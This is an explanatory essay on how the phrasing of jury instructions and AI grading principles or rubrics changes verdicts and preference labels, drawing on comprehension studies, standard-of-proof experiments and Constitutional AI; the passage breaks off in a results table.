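# How the wording of written criteria changes judgments made by human and AI evaluators

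## How written criteria reach a verdict or a label

A criterion is a written statement that an evaluator must apply when judging a case. Examples include jury instructions, the lines of an examiner's marking scheme, the guidelines technology companies give workers who rate their chatbots' answers, and the short principles AI developers give language models that do the rating instead. In all these settings, one party writes the criteria and another applies them, usually with little chance to ask what the writer meant. Experiments on people and language models have shown that changing the phrasing can change the decision, sometimes even when the writer intended no change in meaning.

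Drafters often revise criteria in order to change decisions. A legislature that narrows the definition of a crime, for example, expects fewer convictions. The problem is when decisions change because the wording changed but the meaning did not. Recognising these cases requires knowing how a written text leads to a decision, which happens quite differently in American jury trials and in the training of AI models on AI feedback.

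### From the judge's instructions to a verdict

In an American trial, the judge determines the law and the jury decides the facts, according to the *Handbook for Trial Jurors* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The judge must explain the law to people who have never studied it. After the evidence and closing arguments, the judge reads them instructions on what the crime or civil wrong consists of, which side must prove it and how firmly (beyond a reasonable doubt in a criminal trial), and how they may use certain evidence. The jurors then withdraw, elect a foreperson and discuss the case. If they have a question, they write it down and a bailiff takes it to the judge, as one Ohio court describes in *How Does a Jury Decide a Case*. They then return a verdict, normally without giving reasons.

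The trial of Luis Marin in 1982 went through all these steps. Prosecutors accused Marin, a busboy, of setting a fire that killed twenty-six people at a New York conference center. During deliberations, the jurors asked the judge whether "intent" covered what the accused was thinking at the time. They convicted him, but four days later the judge threw out the conviction because the circumstantial evidence left other explanations open. *Toward Criminal Jury Instructions that Jurors Can Understand* (Severance, Greene and Loftus, 1984) presents the case as an example of a judge and jury understanding the same legal concepts differently. That is plausible, though the judge may simply have weighed the evidence differently.

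Judges have not always instructed juries. Tiersma (2001), in *The Rocky Road to Legal Reform*, recounts an English land case of 1314 in which the jurors protested that they were not men of law, and the judge replied, "Say what you feel." English judges now explain the law aloud in their own words. American courts instead use pattern instructions, which are standard statements of the law that committees of judges and lawyers write for use in any trial that raises the point. These grew out of a 1935 proposal by William Palmer, a Los Angeles judge, that a committee compile approved instructions for civil cases so that lawyers and judges would not have to draft new ones for every trial. Many states copied the resulting book.

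The early committees took their language from statutes and the opinions of higher courts because it already had official approval. This was a strong defence against appeals, since it is hard to fault a judge for reading out the statute. But it worked much less well for informing jurors, because legislators and judges had written the language for lawyers. Tiersma notes that one version of the reasonable doubt instruction, still in use when he wrote, came word for word from a Massachusetts case of 1850. California's drafters said in 1950 that an instruction had to state the law correctly "regardless of who is capable of understanding it."

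States differ in how closely they require trial judges to follow pattern jury instructions. Illinois prescribes its pattern instructions in criminal cases, and its supreme court approves an instruction only after trial courts have tested it, according to the Office of the Illinois Courts' *Illinois Pattern Criminal Jury Instructions*. California's rule of court strongly encourages judges to use the official text but lets them depart from it where another instruction would state the law more accurately and jurors would understand it (Judicial Council of California, *Jury Instructions*, a 2023 proposal to amend the rule). A 1977 Missouri case, described in Steele and Thornburg's *Jury Instructions* (1988), shows a very strict approach. The jurors sent out a note that showed they were confused about whether the claimant had to prove all the elements of a claim or only some. The judge pointed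 them to the relevant instructions and to the word "and" that joined the elements. Everyone agreed that the judge had the law right, but the appellate court still found error, on the theory that an approved pattern instruction needs no clarification.

Given decisions like that one, a cautious judge will not paraphrase an instruction. Severance and Loftus reviewed the records of 405 jury trials in Washington State and found that about a quarter of the juries had sent the judge written questions, many of them about pattern instructions. The judges invariably declined to rephrase the instructions and nearly always told the jurors to reread them. Tiersma thinks this is a rational response to the risk of reversal, because appellate courts rarely overturn a judge for repeating an instruction but do overturn judges for explaining one. There is also a political reason, since declaring a standard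 instruction defective may give dozens or hundreds of prisoners convicted under it grounds to reopen their cases.

Courts guard against wording effects by keeping the wording fixed. Every jury in the state hears the same sentence, but this doesn't guarantee that juries will all interpret it the same way or give it its intended legal meaning.

### From a principle to a preference label

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing, and at that stage it will reproduce harmful text as readily as any other. Developers then adjust it toward the behavior they want. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the dominant method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in four steps. Human annotators rank alternative responses by a criterion such as harmfulness. The developer combines the rankings where several annotators have judged the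 same response. A second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to score any response. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score well. A record that one response was preferred to another is called a preference label, and the method uses tens of thousands of them.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model. They supplied a list of written principles, which they called a constitution because it governed everything that followed. The general term for such a list is a principle set. The wording of the principles plays a part in both stages of their procedure.

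In the first stage, a model corrects its own answers. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would help with nearly anything. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, of which people had written 42,496 and a model had generated the rest. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to identify how its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and to rewrite the answer without those faults. The new answer called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, and each round used a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the revised answers and ordinary helpful ones.

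In the second stage this new model produced two responses to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge compared them. An AI judge is a language model that reads a criterion and a case and returns a verdict, a score or a preference. Here it received the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a second list of sixteen, and the two responses marked (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is:". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers had no need to wait for a bare choice. They took the probabilities of the two answers and rescaled them to add up to one:

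p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If p was 0.7, the label recorded a 70 percent preference for the first response. In a variant, the AI judge wrote out its reasoning before answering. It then tended to put nearly all the probability on one response, and the researchers got better results when they limited the figure to between 40 and 60 percent. They trained a preference model on the 182,831 harmlessness labels, one per prompt, and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. This model corresponds to the reward model in Coyne's account. The last step was reinforcement learning with its scores as the reward.

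Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and say that such a small amount of text deserves careful study because so much depends on it. By 2026, the text is often much longer. Many developers use rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria for a task. An AI judge marks each criterion, and a program adds up the marks into a score or a training reward. Anthropic's present constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are long documents that give reasons and priorities as well as rules. Longer texts make some meanings clearer, but they also contain more sentences whose wording might matter.

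Bai and colleagues rotated randomly among sixteen principles, whereas a court fixes one wording and defends it. They report, as a qualitative observation, that this made the preference model notably more robust than using one principle to produce all the labels. The principles differed in substance as well as wording. Some asked for the less harmful response, another for the more friendly and socially acceptable one, and another for the one most like what Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi might say. Mixing them may well dilute the quirks of any single phrasing, but it doesn't show whether a particular label would have changed if the same principle had been phrased differently.

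### When a judgment should move

An evaluator should pass two tests. Its verdict should stay the same under an equivalent rewording, which is a change of words intended to preserve the criterion's meaning, and should move in the right direction when the meaning changes. Both tests are needed because an evaluator that ignored the criterion altogether would pass the first perfectly, and one that reacted to every altered comma would often pass the second.

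Here are two invented responses to the earlier wifi request. Response A refuses and calls the user a thief. Response B is friendly and suggests asking the neighbor, but adds that many people never change their router's factory password. The first wording below is the opening of a principle that Bai and colleagues used, and the other two are variations on it.

| Version | Wording | What the AI judge should do |
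|---|---|---|
| Original | Choose the response that is less harmful. | Choose either; say it chooses B, because the insult seems worse than the hint |
| Equivalent | Of these two responses, select the less harmful one. | Choose B again |
| Stricter | Choose the response that is less harmful, and count any encouragement of illegal activity, however slight, as the greater harm. | Choose A |

A flip is a change in the verdict on the same case after the criterion is reworded. A flip between the first two rows is a fault because their wordings are equivalent. The flip from B to A in the third row is correct, provided the remark about passwords counts as encouragement. If the AI judge had chosen A at the start, it should have kept that choice under the stricter wording. If p is the probability that the AI judge prefers A, the equivalent wording should leave p unchanged and the stricter wording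 should never lower it. The stricter wording should also have no effect on pairs in which neither response encourages anything illegal.

It is hard to decide which row a real rewording belongs in. In the principle from which the original comes, "less harmful" is followed by "paying close attention to whether each response encourages illegal, unethical or immoral activity." The longer version is equivalent to the short one if this clause is read as a reminder of what harm already includes, but stricter if it is read as an order to give illegality extra weight. Coyne gives examples of questions for annotators in which the difference is larger and still easy to miss. "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for a prediction about other people, while "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" asks for a decision. A person could sensibly answer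 yes to one and no to the other.

In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers picked the more harmless of two responses, which probably favored bland refusals. For their 2022 comparisons, Bai and colleagues deliberately changed what this choice meant by telling workers to prefer the less evasive response when two were equally harmless. The measured gap in harmlessness between a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness was then much smaller than before. The new instruction would be expected to narrow the gap, since the model trained for both was the more evasive one. But the researchers had also changed their supplier of workers, so the whole reduction cannot be attributed to the instruction.

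### How far jurors and AI judges are comparable

Two papers support comparing AI feedback to law. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, compare drafting principles to legislation, applying them to adjudication, and updating the model to enforcement. They add that legal systems have institutions that police interpretation, such as appellate review, and that AI training has nothing comparable. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who extend the pattern of past decisions to new cases. In the labeling step, however, an AI judge is more like a juror, because it applies a text that somebody else wrote and its choice does not bind later ones. One difference is that Bai and colleagues placed a few worked examples before each comparison, whereas jurors get none.

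A more serious difference is that jurors deliberate. An AI judge in this procedure reads alone, whereas twelve jurors can correct or spread one another's misreadings. In a Texas collision case that Steele and Thornburg recount, one juror insisted that a "yes" to a question about avoiding the crash would label the young driver a criminal, and a second juror changed his vote because of this mistake. The state's supreme court acknowledged the misreading but refused a new trial. An experiment in which people read an instruction and answer by themselves may therefore overstate or understate how the same wording would affect a jury.

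An AI judge has the written criteria in its prompt for every case, while jurors traditionally heard their instructions only once. Jurors in most trials now receive written copies, according to a survey of court practices that the ABA Journal reported in *States Don’t See ‘Vanishing Trials’*. Steele and Thornburg cite experiments from the early 1970s in which juries that had only heard the instructions spent 6 percent of their deliberations applying them, compared with 14 percent for juries that had the text. Some apparent effects of wording in the older jury research may be effects of memory, and a language model with the criteria in its prompt has no equivalent difficulty remembering the text.

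An AI judge may also apply the same criteria to far more cases than a jury does. A jury decides one case, and although many other juries receive the same pattern instruction, they may misread it in different ways. In the procedure of Bai and colleagues, a single AI judge applied each principle to about 11,400 comparisons on average. If an accident of phrasing changed one label in twenty, it would alter about 570 labels per principle, and these errors would tend not to cancel out because the same judge would make the same mistake each time.

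## What readers fail to understand in jury instructions

An instruction cannot guide jurors who do not understand it, however carefully a committee worded it. Since the 1970s, psychologists, linguists and a few lawyers have tried to measure how much jurors understand, and their figures range from about 6 percent to almost 90 percent. Some instructions are much harder than others, but a good deal of this range comes from differences in how the researchers tested understanding.

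### Three tests of comprehension

In a paraphrase task, people hear or read an instruction and explain it in their own words, and researchers check the explanation against a list of legally important points. In a true/false test, people judge whether statements about the instruction are correct. In a scenario test, people apply the instruction to the facts of a new case and decide it.

Researchers can test in different ways whether jurors understand that the plaintiff in a civil case has the burden of proof. To score in a paraphrase task, a juror must mention the plaintiff's burden unprompted. In a true/false test, the juror need only reject the statement that the defendant has the burden. A scenario might describe a trial in which the evidence is exactly balanced, and the juror must work out that the plaintiff loses.

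One person could easily get three different scores. Someone who understands a point but forgets to mention it gets nothing for it in a paraphrase task, while someone who understands nothing should still get about half of a true/false test right by guessing. If k is the share of answers a person knows, and the person guesses the rest at even odds, the expected score s is

s = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2s − 1

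If people guess at random when they don't know an answer, a true/false score of 67 percent corresponds to knowing 34 percent of the answers. This estimate is crude because people who firmly believe something false do worse than guessers. Guessing also inflates scores on scenario tests with yes-or-no answers. These tests also require people to pick the right rule and apply it to the facts, so a juror who can recite an instruction may still fail.

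A comprehension score also needs a baseline, since people know some law before they enter the courtroom. Steele and Thornburg describe two early experiments that included a group without instructions. Strawn and Buchanan tested 116 people in Florida, and those who had watched a video of the instructions scored 60 to 70 percent better than those who had not. But 43 percent of the instructed group thought circumstantial evidence was worthless, although the instructions expressly said otherwise. Elwork, Sales and Alfini used a civil injury case and found that people who had heard the pattern instructions scored no higher than people who had heard no instructions.

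### Instructions in the jurors' own words

Later researchers still cite Robert and Veda Charrow's *Making Legal Language Understandable* (1979) as the classic paraphrase study. According to Steele and Thornburg, 35 prospective jurors in Maryland heard fourteen pattern instructions, each played twice, and paraphrased them. To the Charrows, the trouble seemed to come from passive verbs, multiple negatives, misplaced phrases, phrases beginning with "as to", and nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs ("failure" from "fail"). They rewrote the instructions without these features and tested the revised versions on 48 new jurors.

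Comprehension rose by 35 percent overall after the rewriting. It rose by 93 percent for an instruction on agency, the law on when one person answers for the acts of another, and by 52 percent for one on the use of evidence. These gains are relative, so the agency score nearly doubled. The conceptually difficult instructions improved as well, although many lawyers had argued that jurors struggle because the law itself is difficult. The overall gain does not measure each feature's contribution, because the rewriting removed several features together.

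Steele and Thornburg repeated the exercise with 60 prospective jurors in Dallas and five Texas instructions. Each person heard a tape that mixed pattern and rewritten instructions but never included both versions of the same one. Scorers marked each legally significant point as paraphrased correctly, paraphrased incorrectly or omitted. On average, people correctly paraphrased 12.85 percent of the points in the pattern instructions and about 24 percent in the rewritten ones (the article prints both 23.59 and 24.59). The pattern instruction on "new and independent cause", an event that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the injury, had the lowest score, 5.83 percent, which rose to 29.67 percent with the rewrite. The presumption of innocence instruction improved least, from 17.37 to 23.33 percent.

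Subjects gave no paraphrase for almost 86 percent of the points in the pattern instructions, and an incorrect one for only 1.5 percent. Steele and Thornburg counted the missing paraphrases as failures to understand, which is probably too harsh. The subjects heard each instruction once, without a case to apply it to, and many complained about this. They must have forgotten some points they had understood, or thought them too obvious to mention. The rewritten instructions used numbered lists, and jurors sometimes remembered that a list had five items but not what all five were. But the conditions were equally hard for both versions, so the difference between their scores is better evidence than either score alone.

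The two authors had no special training in linguistics or composition, and their rewriting was mostly ordinary editing. The pattern instruction on accomplices read, "Mere presence alone, however, will not constitute one a party to the offense." In the new version, jurors were told that merely being at the scene of a crime does not make someone an accomplice.

### One sentence taken apart

Legal vocabulary is only part of the difficulty. In *Tackling “Legalese”*, the linguist Randall analyzes a passage from a California instruction on discrepancies in testimony: "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." None of its ten words is a legal term, yet most native speakers find it hard to follow.

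Four of the ten words are negative ("failure", "misrecollection", "not" and "uncommon"), and the listener has to cancel the last two against each other. Three of the words are nominalizations. The verb "recollect" needs a subject and an object, but the noun "recollection" can appear without them, so the listener has to work out who is recollecting what while the judge keeps reading.

We can fix the second sentence one fault at a time. Cancelling the negatives gives "Innocent misrecollection is fairly common." Turning "misrecollection" into a verb with a subject and an object gives "People fairly often misrecollect things innocently." With everyday words, this becomes "People fairly often remember things wrongly without meaning to deceive anyone."

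In 2003, California officially replaced both sentences with one: "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember." It is one word longer than the original two combined and far easier to follow, but not strictly equivalent. "Often" is a stronger claim than "not uncommon". The drafters also dropped "innocent", which reminded jurors that a mistaken witness may still be honest, though "mistakes" probably conveys most of this. If jurors trusted forgetful witnesses more under the new version, some of the change might come from the stronger claim rather than from easier reading.

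### Listening, reading along and plain English

Randall worked with Massachusetts judges and lawyers who wanted evidence that their state's civil instructions needed rewriting. Randall first played six instructions to 58 students, half of whom heard the current wording and half a plain English version. The students then answered 72 true/false questions. At least nine in ten students answered correctly on 30 percent of the questions when they had heard the current wording, and on 52 percent when they had heard the plain version.

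Average scores rose most, from 61 to 82 percent, for the instruction on direct and circumstantial evidence. The new version had one passive verb instead of five and no undefined terms instead of two. It was also longer, at 150 words instead of 109, so brevity cannot explain the improvement. The new version also added an example about a mailman. If a witness saw him put letters in her mailbox, her testimony is direct evidence that he delivered her mail. If she left the mailbox empty and came home to find it full, her testimony is circumstantial evidence. This example may have helped more than removing four passive verbs.

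Randall (2019), in *How Just Is Justice?*, reports two larger experiments with the same six topics. Some participants only listened to the instructions, while others also had the text. The 214 university students in the first experiment did well in every condition, averaging 84.9 percent on the current instructions and 87.4 percent on the plain ones. The difference was significant for only two of the six instructions. University students do not represent the Massachusetts jury pool well, since nearly half its members have no education beyond high school. Randall therefore ran the second experiment with 389 adults of varied education, recruited through Amazon's MTurk crowdwork platform. Their average scores were lower and differed more between conditions.

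| Wording | Listening only | Reading along |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 67% | 80% |
| Plain English | 79% | 85% |

Letting people read the existing instructions as they listened helped about as much as rewriting the instructions in plain English for people who could only listen. Among those who could read along, plain English added just 5 points, and the evidence for that gain is weaker. If the correction for guessing is roughly right, even people who read along in plain English knew only about 70 percent of the answers. Randall suspects that real jurors would do worse, because crowdworkers are used to timed surveys in English and some jurors are not native speakers.

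Randall attributes much of the difficulty to passive verbs and legal jargon. The plain versions kept most of the legal terms but defined each one as soon as it appeared, whereas the current instruction on the standard of proof used "preponderance of the evidence" three times before explaining it. Students did score lower on instructions with more passives and undefined jargon, with a correlation of about −0.7. But with only six instructions, a correlation that strong would turn up by chance about one time in eight. The experiments are convincing evidence that the rewritten instructions were easier to understand, but much weaker evidence that passives and jargon were the reason.

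### Applying an instruction to new facts

In *Reading or Listening Between the Lines*, Grixoni and Demir (2025) tested whether reading jury instructions still helps when the language is already plain. A senior Utah judge recorded seven of the state's plain English civil instructions for the study, and 60 students in five groups of twelve listened to the recording. One group never saw the text, two read along, and two read the text beforehand. Every student then decided five short scenarios by answering "yes", "no" or "don't know", and gave a reason for each answer. In each pair of groups that read the text, only one group kept it while deciding.

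The students got 71 percent right overall. The group that only listened averaged 3.42 out of 5. Those who read along averaged 3.83 if they kept the text and 3.17 if they did not. Those who read first averaged 3.50 if they kept the text and 3.83 if they did not. The pattern of answers did not differ significantly between groups for any of the five scenarios.

This does not contradict Randall. With groups of twelve and scores this variable, two averages would have to differ by about 0.85, or 17 percentage points, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Reading along raised the scores of Randall's crowdworkers by only 13 points on the current wording. Grixoni and Demir suggest another reason, that Utah's plain language may have left little for a written copy to improve.

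The students' reasons are more informative than their scores. Of the 300 answers, 141 were right and based on a correct reading of the instructions. Another 65 were right but based on a wrong reading, so about three in ten of the right answers came from a misunderstanding. In 16 cases, a student read the instruction correctly but did not give the right answer.

One scenario was about how much proof a civil case requires. A student answered it correctly but gave the reason that "everyone in the trial should be saying the truth", which has nothing to do with the rule. Another scenario involved destroyed records, and the instruction allowed jurors to assume that the records would have hurt whoever destroyed them. A second student, who had the text at hand, found and quoted this passage but could not tell what it meant for the defendant. Yes-or-no scoring would count the first student as understanding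 the instruction and the second as not understanding it.

The hardest scenario was the only one that required students to weigh evidence using their own experience instead of following a clear rule. Only 25 of the 60 students got it right, and 17 chose "don't know". Earlier studies also found such difficulties. Severance and colleagues found that students without legal training had trouble both understanding and applying pattern instructions. In an experiment by Elwork and colleagues, people gave verdicts that did not fit their own understanding of negligence law.

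### Whether misunderstanding changes verdicts

Poor comprehension of jury instructions could affect verdicts, because jurors do seem to use them. Steele and Thornburg sent questionnaires to people who had served on 155 juries, and analyzed the 133 juries from which at least two people replied. They estimated that 61 percent of juries reread all the instructions aloud and 87 percent discussed them. In 37 percent, jurors openly disagreed about what an instruction meant. Most of these juries agreed on a meaning before the verdict, although it may have been wrong.

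Deliberation corrects some errors, but not many. Forston tested 114 experienced jurors in Iowa individually, then had them answer the same questions in groups of six that had to agree unanimously. The groups did 10 to 14 percent better than the average individual, though this may exaggerate the benefit, since everyone had already taken the test once. Still, 86 percent of the groups with a criminal case gave a wrong answer about what counts as proof of guilt. In another experiment, Hastie, Penrod and Pennington analyzed the discussion of one group of mock jurors. The jurors made seven incorrect statements about the judge's instructions, and fellow jurors corrected only one.

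Misunderstandings have decided some real cases. In *Hoffman v. Deck Masters*, a 1983 Texas case, eight jurors swore that they had misread the instructions on damages and so miscalculated the award. The court let the verdict stand. In experiments, rewriting the instructions has sometimes changed mock verdicts. Yet many misunderstandings must be harmless, because the verdict does not depend on the misunderstood point or because the juror's own idea of the crime happens to lead to the same verdict.

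Olivia Bullock of the University of Florida tested a different possibility, that difficult language makes people more inclined to convict. Her article, *Jargon, Fluency, and Judgment*, appeared in the *Journal of Applied Communication Research* in March 2026. Braccia (2026) describes the experiment in *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?*. More than 1,000 people were randomly assigned to read fictional expert testimony in a financial fraud case, written either with a lot of jargon or in ordinary words. The plain version used "theft" instead of "embezzlement" and "bankruptcy trials" instead of "insolvency litigation". The jargon made the testimony harder to process, and people who found it harder were more likely to vote guilty. They also felt less confident in their decisions and trusted the judicial system less.

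The university's announcement, *Legal jargon increases guilty verdicts, reduces trust in judicial system* (UF News, 2026), explains the result as misplaced blame. People who feel confused and uncertain attribute the feeling to something around them, and in a trial the defendant is an obvious candidate.

This is plausible, but the experiment concerned testimony, not instructions. Jurors who cannot follow the evidence may become suspicious of the defendant, but those who cannot follow the rule might just as easily become more cautious about convicting. Also, people were randomly assigned a version to read, but not how difficult they found it. Less attentive readers might both struggle more and convict more readily, whatever the wording.

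The two versions may also have differed slightly in meaning. Braccia says they contained identical information, but one replacement changed "fraudulent conveyances" to "debt transfers", which removed the word "fraudulent" from the testimony in a fraud trial. Some readers of the jargon version may have voted guilty because the expert's words sounded more like an accusation, rather than because they were harder to read.

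### Restating and applying a criterion in AI judges

Jurors score lower on paraphrasing than on other tasks. An AI judge would probably score highest on it, because it can nearly always paraphrase its criterion fluently. That score would be little evidence of whether it can apply the criterion to a case.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) provides the closest measurement of this gap. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven models and 32 concepts. The researchers asked a model to define a concept and, if the definition was correct, gave it questions that required using the concept, such as classifying examples. They called the share of these questions that it got wrong the potemkin rate:

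potemkin rate = P(wrong use | correct definition)

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time, but their potemkin rates were high in every domain, meaning they often misapplied concepts they had defined correctly. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sometimes explained a concept correctly and then misused it. Newer models may well do better. The concepts also weren't grading criteria, so we can't apply these rates directly to AI judges.

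Few tests from 2025 or 2026 measure both how well an AI judge knows a rule and how well it applies the rule to facts. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, gives separate scores for knowledge of legal doctrine and for subsumption, the step of applying a rule to the facts. But these scores are for the models that answer the legal questions. The AI judge that assigns the scores does not take the same test, although the researchers do compare its grades with those of human graders.

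Other studies examine only how evaluators apply the criteria. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o had both the evaluation criteria and the correct legal analysis when it graded papers that several models had written for a Polish legal examination. The human examiners' scores for a strong paper and the weakest one differed by 29 points, while GPT-4o's highest and lowest scores differed by only 5. GPT-4o gave very high marks for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument, and largely overlooked the weaknesses that the examiners had listed. Having the correct analysis evidently did not ensure that it applied the criteria as the examiners did. GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer ones have some of the same difficulty.

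*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) collects cases in which AI judges overlooked an explicit requirement or added one of their own. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right software filter because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard, though the rubric did not require this. Another AI judge rewarded a response for being in English, like the user's request, applying a general norm about matching languages instead of the criterion it was given.

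Agreement with human graders does not show whether an AI judge has followed the rubric. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) notes that evaluations rarely check whether a verdict follows from the stated rubric. Suppose a rubric asks for safety and concision without ranking them, and one response is safer while the other is shorter. An AI judge and a person may both choose the safer response, even though the rubric gives no reason to prefer it. Like the students who were right for the wrong reason, the AI judge would be scored as correct for a decision it did not derive from the instructions.

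## Wording that sets how much proof is enough

An evaluator who understands every word of a criterion still needs to know how sure to be before applying it. Threshold wording is meant to settle this by specifying how strong the evidence or how serious the fault must be. The most studied example is "beyond a reasonable doubt". The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1970 that the Constitution requires this level of proof for a criminal conviction, but it has never made trial judges define the phrase, and it gives those who do great freedom. American judges therefore explain the standard in many different ways, and researchers have tested whether the explanations lead to different verdicts.

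### A verdict as a threshold

MacCoun (1984), in *Modeling the Impact of Extralegal Bias and Defined Standards of Proof*, treated the standard of proof as a threshold. In the simplest version, a juror estimates the probability p that the defendant is guilty and votes guilty if p is above the threshold t. An explanation of the standard contains no evidence about the defendant, so it should change t but not p.

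MacCoun also proposed that a juror's threshold depends on how bad the two possible mistakes seem. Let C be the cost of convicting an innocent person and A the cost of acquitting a guilty one. The expected cost of a conviction is (1 − p)C, and that of an acquittal is pA. Convicting is the less costly choice when

p > C / (C + A)

A juror who thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, or about 91 percent. For a juror who thinks it is only three times as bad, 75 percent is enough. An instruction can therefore move the threshold without mentioning how certain jurors must be. Wisconsin's jury instruction, for example, warns jurors against using doubt "to escape the responsibility of a decision", which may make a wrongful acquittal feel like the worse mistake.

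The effect of a lower threshold depends on the case. Suppose a rewording lowers every juror's threshold from 90 to 85 percent, and jurors' estimates in each of three trials are spread evenly across the range shown.

| Jurors' estimates of the probability of guilt | Guilty votes, threshold 90% | Guilty votes, threshold 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 75 to 95% | 25% | 50% |
| 92 to 100% | 100% | 100% |

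Guilty votes double in the middle trial and don't change in the others. The increase always equals the share of jurors whose estimates lie between the old and new thresholds. So an experimenter who picks a case with very weak or very strong evidence will find no effect, even if the rewording moved every juror's threshold.

Conklin (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt Ratcheting*, argues that most real trials are close cases, because prosecutors drop weak cases and defendants facing strong ones plead guilty. Conklin imagines trials in which the probability of guilt runs from 70 to 95 percent, and compares thresholds of 75.2 and 81.7 percent, the averages among conservative and liberal students in a survey. Conklin calculates conviction rates of 85.1 and 38 percent, but if the cases are evenly spread, the correct rates are 79 percent, from (95 − 75.2)/25, and 53 percent. The argument that a small difference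 in the threshold can greatly change the conviction rate still holds, since a 6.5-point difference in the threshold produces a 26-point difference in convictions.

The survey also showed how much thresholds vary when the wording stays the same. Conklin asked 98 students to read a short criminal case, give a verdict, and then state the minimum certainty that would count as "beyond a reasonable doubt". Students who read about a man accused of assaulting an elderly woman on a dare set the threshold at 61.9 percent on average, while those who read about an exhausted student clerk accused of selling one can of beer to a twenty-year-old set it at 80.2 percent. About one student in seven chose 50 percent or less, which would not be enough to win even a civil case. Because the verdict came first, some students may have chosen a figure that justified it. But if sympathy for the defendant can move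 the threshold by 18 points, factors other than the wording of an instruction can strongly affect how much proof people require.

### Strict words, loose words and numbers

Norbert Kerr and colleagues published one of the earliest experiments on this wording in 1976. According to Temple Law School, they found a lower conviction rate when the instruction required jurors to be "sure and certain" of guilt than when it said they "need not be absolutely sure". *Reasonable Doubt*, an article on Colorado's instructions, explains that a third version left reasonable doubt undefined. The strict and loose versions differ in meaning, so jurors who convicted less often under the strict one were following it correctly. The experiment is good evidence that jurors pay attention to wording about how much proof is needed, but it doesn't show that they react to differences in phrasing that aren't meant to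 change the standard.

The timing of an instruction can matter as well as its wording. Temple Law School also describes a 1979 experiment by Kassin and Wrightsman, in which mock jurors who heard the reasonable doubt instruction before the evidence were more likely to vote to acquit than those who heard it at the end.

Jurors seem less sensitive to differences between the legal standards of proof. In civil cases, American courts use two standards lower than the criminal standard, "beyond a reasonable doubt". "Preponderance of the evidence" means a claim is more likely true than not, and "clear and convincing evidence" means it is highly probable. Conklin cites a review by Stoffelmayr and Diamond that describes several studies in which participants favored the defendant no more often under the criminal standard than under "clear and convincing evidence". In one study, even "preponderance of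 the evidence" produced the same verdicts as "beyond a reasonable doubt".

Defining standards of proof with numbers works better than defining them in words. Kagehiro and Stanton reported in 1985 that the usual verbal definitions of the three standards did not have their intended effect on verdicts. Definitions stated as probabilities did, and there were fewer verdicts for the plaintiff as the required probability rose. But courts don't let judges use numbers to define reasonable doubt. In a 1983 Nevada case that Conklin cites, the court held that a judge made a reversible error by putting reasonable doubt at about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten.

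In *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt* (2017), Michael Cicchini, a criminal defense lawyer in Wisconsin, proposes a model jury instruction that ranks the standards of proof without using numbers. It first describes the two civil standards and tells jurors that the proof in a criminal case must be stronger than either requires. It then tells them to acquit unless the proof satisfies them beyond a reasonable doubt, even if they think the charge is probably true or highly probable. The legal meaning of the standard doesn't change, but jurors no longer have to guess where it lies.

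Cicchini later tested this approach on mock jurors who all read the same case. Jurors whose instruction compared the standards of proof acquitted at a rate 30 percent higher than jurors who were given the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" with no definition. They also required more confidence in the defendant's guilt before they would convict. These results fit the threshold model well, but a comparison with an undefined phrase cannot show whether contrast works better than other kinds of definition.

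Some definitions of reasonable doubt may lower the standard of proof. Many courts describe a reasonable doubt as one that would make a careful person hesitate in an important personal matter. But people often go ahead with a marriage or a new job despite serious doubts. Cicchini quotes a 2015 study by Dhami and colleagues, which concluded that this "doubt-hesitate" wording lowered the standard considerably and made false convictions more likely.

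### Told to search for the truth

Wisconsin's pattern jury instruction tells jurors to give the defendant the benefit of every reasonable doubt, then ends by saying that they "are not to search for doubt. You are to search for the truth." Defense lawyers have long objected that a juror searching for the truth will side with whichever story seems more likely, which is the civil standard. Appellate courts have often criticized such language but let convictions stand, reasoning that jurors will follow the reasonable doubt instruction anyway. In effect, the courts treat the instruction as equivalent with or without those two sentences.

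Cicchini and White (2016) tested this assumption in *Truth or Doubt?* They recruited 300 people through MTurk and kept data from 298. Everyone read the lawyers' closing arguments and the same summary of a sexual touching case, which came down to an accusation and a denial. They then randomly gave each person one of three instructions. One explained reasonable doubt, another added the truth sentences to that explanation, and the third gave the truth sentences without mentioning reasonable doubt.

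In *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts* (2017), the same researchers repeated the main comparison with 248 people. They used a different accusation, left out the closing arguments, and replaced the 269-word explanation of reasonable doubt with a 94-word one.

| Instruction | Guilty votes, 2016 | Guilty votes, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable doubt only | 16 of 100 (16%) | 28 of 124 (22.6%) |
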